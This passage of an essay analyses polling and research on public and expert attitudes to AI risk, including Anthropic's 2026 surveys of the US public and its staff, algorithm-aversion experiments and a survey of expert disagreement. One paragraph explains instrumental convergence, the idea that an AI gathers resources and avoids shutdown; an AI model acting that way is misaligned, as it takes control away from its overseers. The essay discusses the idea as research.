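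| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise in concern about AI came between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT made AI widely discussed. Concern hardly changed after that, while METR's estimates of AI's time horizon rose from a few minutes to more than 16 hours. If people had been dismissing AI because of its mistakes, concern should have grown as the mistakes became rarer. This is only indirect evidence against that explanation, because Pew asks about AI in daily life and many people answer with their jobs in mind.

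Young adults are an exception. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that concern among people under 30 was still rising and had reached 55%. In the Fox News poll, voters under 30 were three times as likely as those over 64 to use AI every month. Young adults have presumably seen more of AI's mistakes as a result, but this has not reassured them.

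Other polls have shifted at different times. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points to 55% in the year to March 2026. It was 53% in late September, so three weeks of headlines about extinction had not increased it. In surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, attitudes improved for two years before worsening in 2026. Semafor reports that nearly four in ten now say AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.

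Americans are more pessimistic about AI than people in most other countries. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a 32-country Ipsos survey, found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a similar result from Gallup, which called it the "Paradox of the Worried West" because people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear the future more. Familiarity with chatbots evidently does not put people at ease. But these results don't establish that using AI causes the worry, because rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways, including how many people have office jobs they could lose.

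### Anthropic's two surveys

The best evidence on what people think AI can do comes from two surveys that Anthropic ran in August 2026, one of the American public and one of its own staff. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, Morning Consult polled 10,980 adults between 11 and 23 August, and 1,334 staff answered an internal survey between 9 and 12 August. Most of the questions were the same, and *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the results. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* gives further figures.

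| Belief | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would | About 25% | About 25% |
| AI will be able to carry out a study by itself by 2027 | 38% | About 90% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work that AI will be able to do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |

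The public and the people who build AI gave today's systems much the same rating on complex tasks, but disagreed about how fast AI will improve. So they more or less agree on premise 1 and disagree on premise 3, as did the podcast guests whom Koçak and colleagues studied. A common explanation for public doubt is that people do not know what AI can already do, perhaps because, as Karpathy argued, they have tried only outdated versions. If that were the main cause, the public should have rated today's AI much lower than its builders did.

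Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public said that AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of staff. Exponential growth bias could explain why someone expects an ability in 2045 that arrives in 2030, but if "never" is wrong, it is a different kind of mistake.

Even so, the public expects a great deal of AI. When Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults about the Nobel-level discovery again in September, 44% expected one by 2030, up from 39%. The researchers also put each person's answers into an economic model. The median American's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, and the median Anthropic employee's implied 17.1%. Actual growth the year before the survey was 2.2%, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查：大多数员工相信到 2030 年 AI 能完成至少八成工作*. Few respondents would have predicted 5.4% growth if asked directly, but their separate beliefs about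 AI together imply it.

Events since August have favoured the staff. The Riemann hypothesis was proved in November, and although mathematics has no Nobel prize, the proof is surely a discovery of that rank. The forecasts about people's own jobs have not yet been settled.

The public and the staff agree less about the present than the first row of the table suggests. The percentages are equal, but a quarter of the public may have been going by headlines and a quarter of the staff by what they had watched a model do. Their reported results from using AI also differ widely. Among Americans who use it at work, 26% said that a task it suits takes a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 59% of staff. Doubt might therefore still come partly from not knowing how much a practised user with good tools can get out of today's AI.

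TecnoAndroid's article argues that privileged access to new models cannot explain the split, because it would also have affected the answers about today's AI. This argument is hasty, because staff can try models the public has not seen and compare each one with the last, which could teach them more about the rate of improvement than about the current level.

Americans are also more likely than Anthropic's employees to have manual or service jobs, and they have smaller budgets for AI tools. But even Americans in computing, engineering and science who use AI regularly expected it to be able to do only 40% of their work by 2030. That is 12 points above the public's average, so differences in jobs and AI use account for only about a quarter of the 47-point gap between the public and Anthropic's staff.

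Much of the rest may come from self-selection. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and once there they benefit if others come to expect it too. The public survey has a weakness too, because Morning Consult usually relies on online panels that people choose to join, and Roser left out samples of that kind.

According to the Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the researchers attribute the split to different experience of AI, mainly because the two groups seem to reason alike about the economy. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. These findings don't directly measure fear of catastrophe, since a person can expect Nobel-level AI and look forward to it.

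### Seeing a machine make a mistake

In 2015 the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published five experiments on what they called algorithm aversion. In several of them, participants read the applications of real business students and forecast how well each student had done. A statistical model also made forecasts, which were better on average than the participants'. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's. In the first experiment, about two-thirds of those who had not seen the model make forecasts chose it, compared with about a quarter of those who had seen it make forecasts, some of which were wrong. Seeing people make larger errors did not make participants similarly reluctant to rely on people.

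Later experiments narrowed the finding. Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported in 2019 that people often gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm, so there is no general dislike of machines. In 2021 Benedikt Berger and colleagues found that people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they did not know. After seeing both make mistakes, they relied less on the algorithm than on the human, but that difference disappeared when the algorithm visibly improved with practice.

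Perhaps people lose trust in a machine after it makes mistakes because they assume it will keep making them. That assumption is sound for a fixed statistical model but often false for AI products, because a new version may not repeat the old one's mistakes. A user who gave up after a bad answer in 2024 never saw the next version. Such a user assumed, as the sceptics did, that a temporary limit would last.

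However, these experiments measured whether people would rely on an algorithm, and someone can refuse to rely on a system and still fear it. Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask about 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and worries. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic study reveals what users expect from AI and what worries them*, the most common worry was unreliability, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3% and loss of autonomy and control at 21.9%. People who agree to be interviewed by a chatbot are not a typical sample, but many of them worried about AI because it makes mistakes, much as Deborah Raji did.

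### Why the companies' warnings sound suspicious

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* explains the public's reaction to the September warnings by comparing two imaginary people. One is a mid-career manager who uses AI as a better search engine and an email editor, finds it sometimes delightful and sometimes unimpressive, and doesn't understand the excitement. The other is a data scientist at Anthropic who works with rapidly improving models all day and spends the evenings discussing them with people who do the same.

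Almost anything the company tells the manager will sound wrong. If it claims that today's AI will transform people's lives, the manager thinks of the emails and doesn't see why AI is such a big deal. If it warns that tomorrow's AI could be catastrophic, the manager wonders why the company is hurrying to build it, and the warning sounds like hypocrisy or advertising. Axios adds that laboratories work with new models weeks before anyone else sees them. They are often warning about progress that outsiders cannot check.

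The account explains distrust of the companies well, but distrust has not led most people to dismiss the danger. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were concerned about human survival. Those figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% of Americans must hold both views. Many of them may be worried because people they distrust are building a powerful technology. The marketing argument evidently doesn't reassure a large part of the public, though it is popular among commentators as a reason to relax.

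### Attempts to change minds

Telling people that powerful AI is close may not be enough to make them support action. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* with a 2024 survey of Americans. Some participants read that experts expected transformative AI in 2026, others read 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no date. The dates had little effect on support for responses such as retraining workers or paying everyone a basic income. The study was about jobs, so people might respond differently to a date for a catastrophe.

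Headlines can move opinion a little, as Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found, but nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

Long discussion between well-informed people has done little to narrow their disagreement about AI risk. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and had them discuss their disagreement for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, which left the worried group's estimate more than 150 times as high.

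Demonstrations of ability might persuade people better than dates or arguments, because they address the belief that today's limits will last. In Berger's experiment, watching an algorithm improve made up for having watched it fail. This is encouraging, but the experiment used a simple forecasting task and measured only how much people relied on the algorithm. A closer test would show some people a recent chatbot's mistakes and show others how successive models since 2022 answered the same questions. It would then ask both groups what they expect AI to be able to do by 2030 and how dangerous they think that would be. Seeing the improvement could easily change the two answers by different amounts.

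In Anthropic's survey, 56% of Americans who regularly use AI at work expected it to be able to do at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never used it. The tasks ranged from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. Using AI may have raised people's expectations, but people who expect a lot from AI also have more reason to start using it.

### What experts know and what they fear

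Expertise does not lead people to a single view of AI either. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed the American public and AI experts in 2024 and found the experts far more positive. PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* reports that 73% of the experts thought AI would be good for jobs, against 23% of the public. It adds that the experts had written for or presented at an AI conference in 2023 or 2024 and that their work or research related to AI, so many of them had careers that depended on it. Anthropic's staff depend on AI even more, yet most of them expect American unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, about three times its current level.

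The 2025 survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* tested whether experts who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe tend to be less familiar with the subject. Severin Field, who ran it, emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies, about two-thirds of them from academic researchers. The largest group on the mailing list was people who had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Respondents rated their familiarity with four ideas from safety research and four from ordinary machine learning, then their agreement with nine statements about risk.

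Many respondents knew little about safety research. 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that almost any aim gives a system reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. They tended to see AI as a tool that people can control, and to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

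The respondents did not divide neatly into worriers and sceptics. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, so at least 19% must have agreed with both. They may think that specialists should work on the problem but that other people need not worry about it.

Field suggests that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. That would help if unfamiliarity with the concepts causes the lack of concern, but the correlation between the two does not establish this. The lack of concern could instead cause the unfamiliarity, because people who think the danger is imaginary have little reason to read about safety. Their unfamiliarity also does not show that they are wrong.

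The sample may also have produced part of the correlation. About a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship in Cambridge for people who work on AI risk. They knew the terms because of their work and had probably chosen that work because they were worried. Mixing even a few such people with conference authors would create a link between familiarity and concern, even if reading about safety had changed no one's mind.

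A sceptic could argue equally well that ignorance of how AI works causes the worry, since the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning. Field's survey did include a way to separate cause from effect, because it randomly assigned each participant to read one of four texts. One was by Stuart Russell on the dangers of advanced AI, and another was a Wired article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. But with only about 28 people per text, the survey could detect a large change of mind but not a small one.
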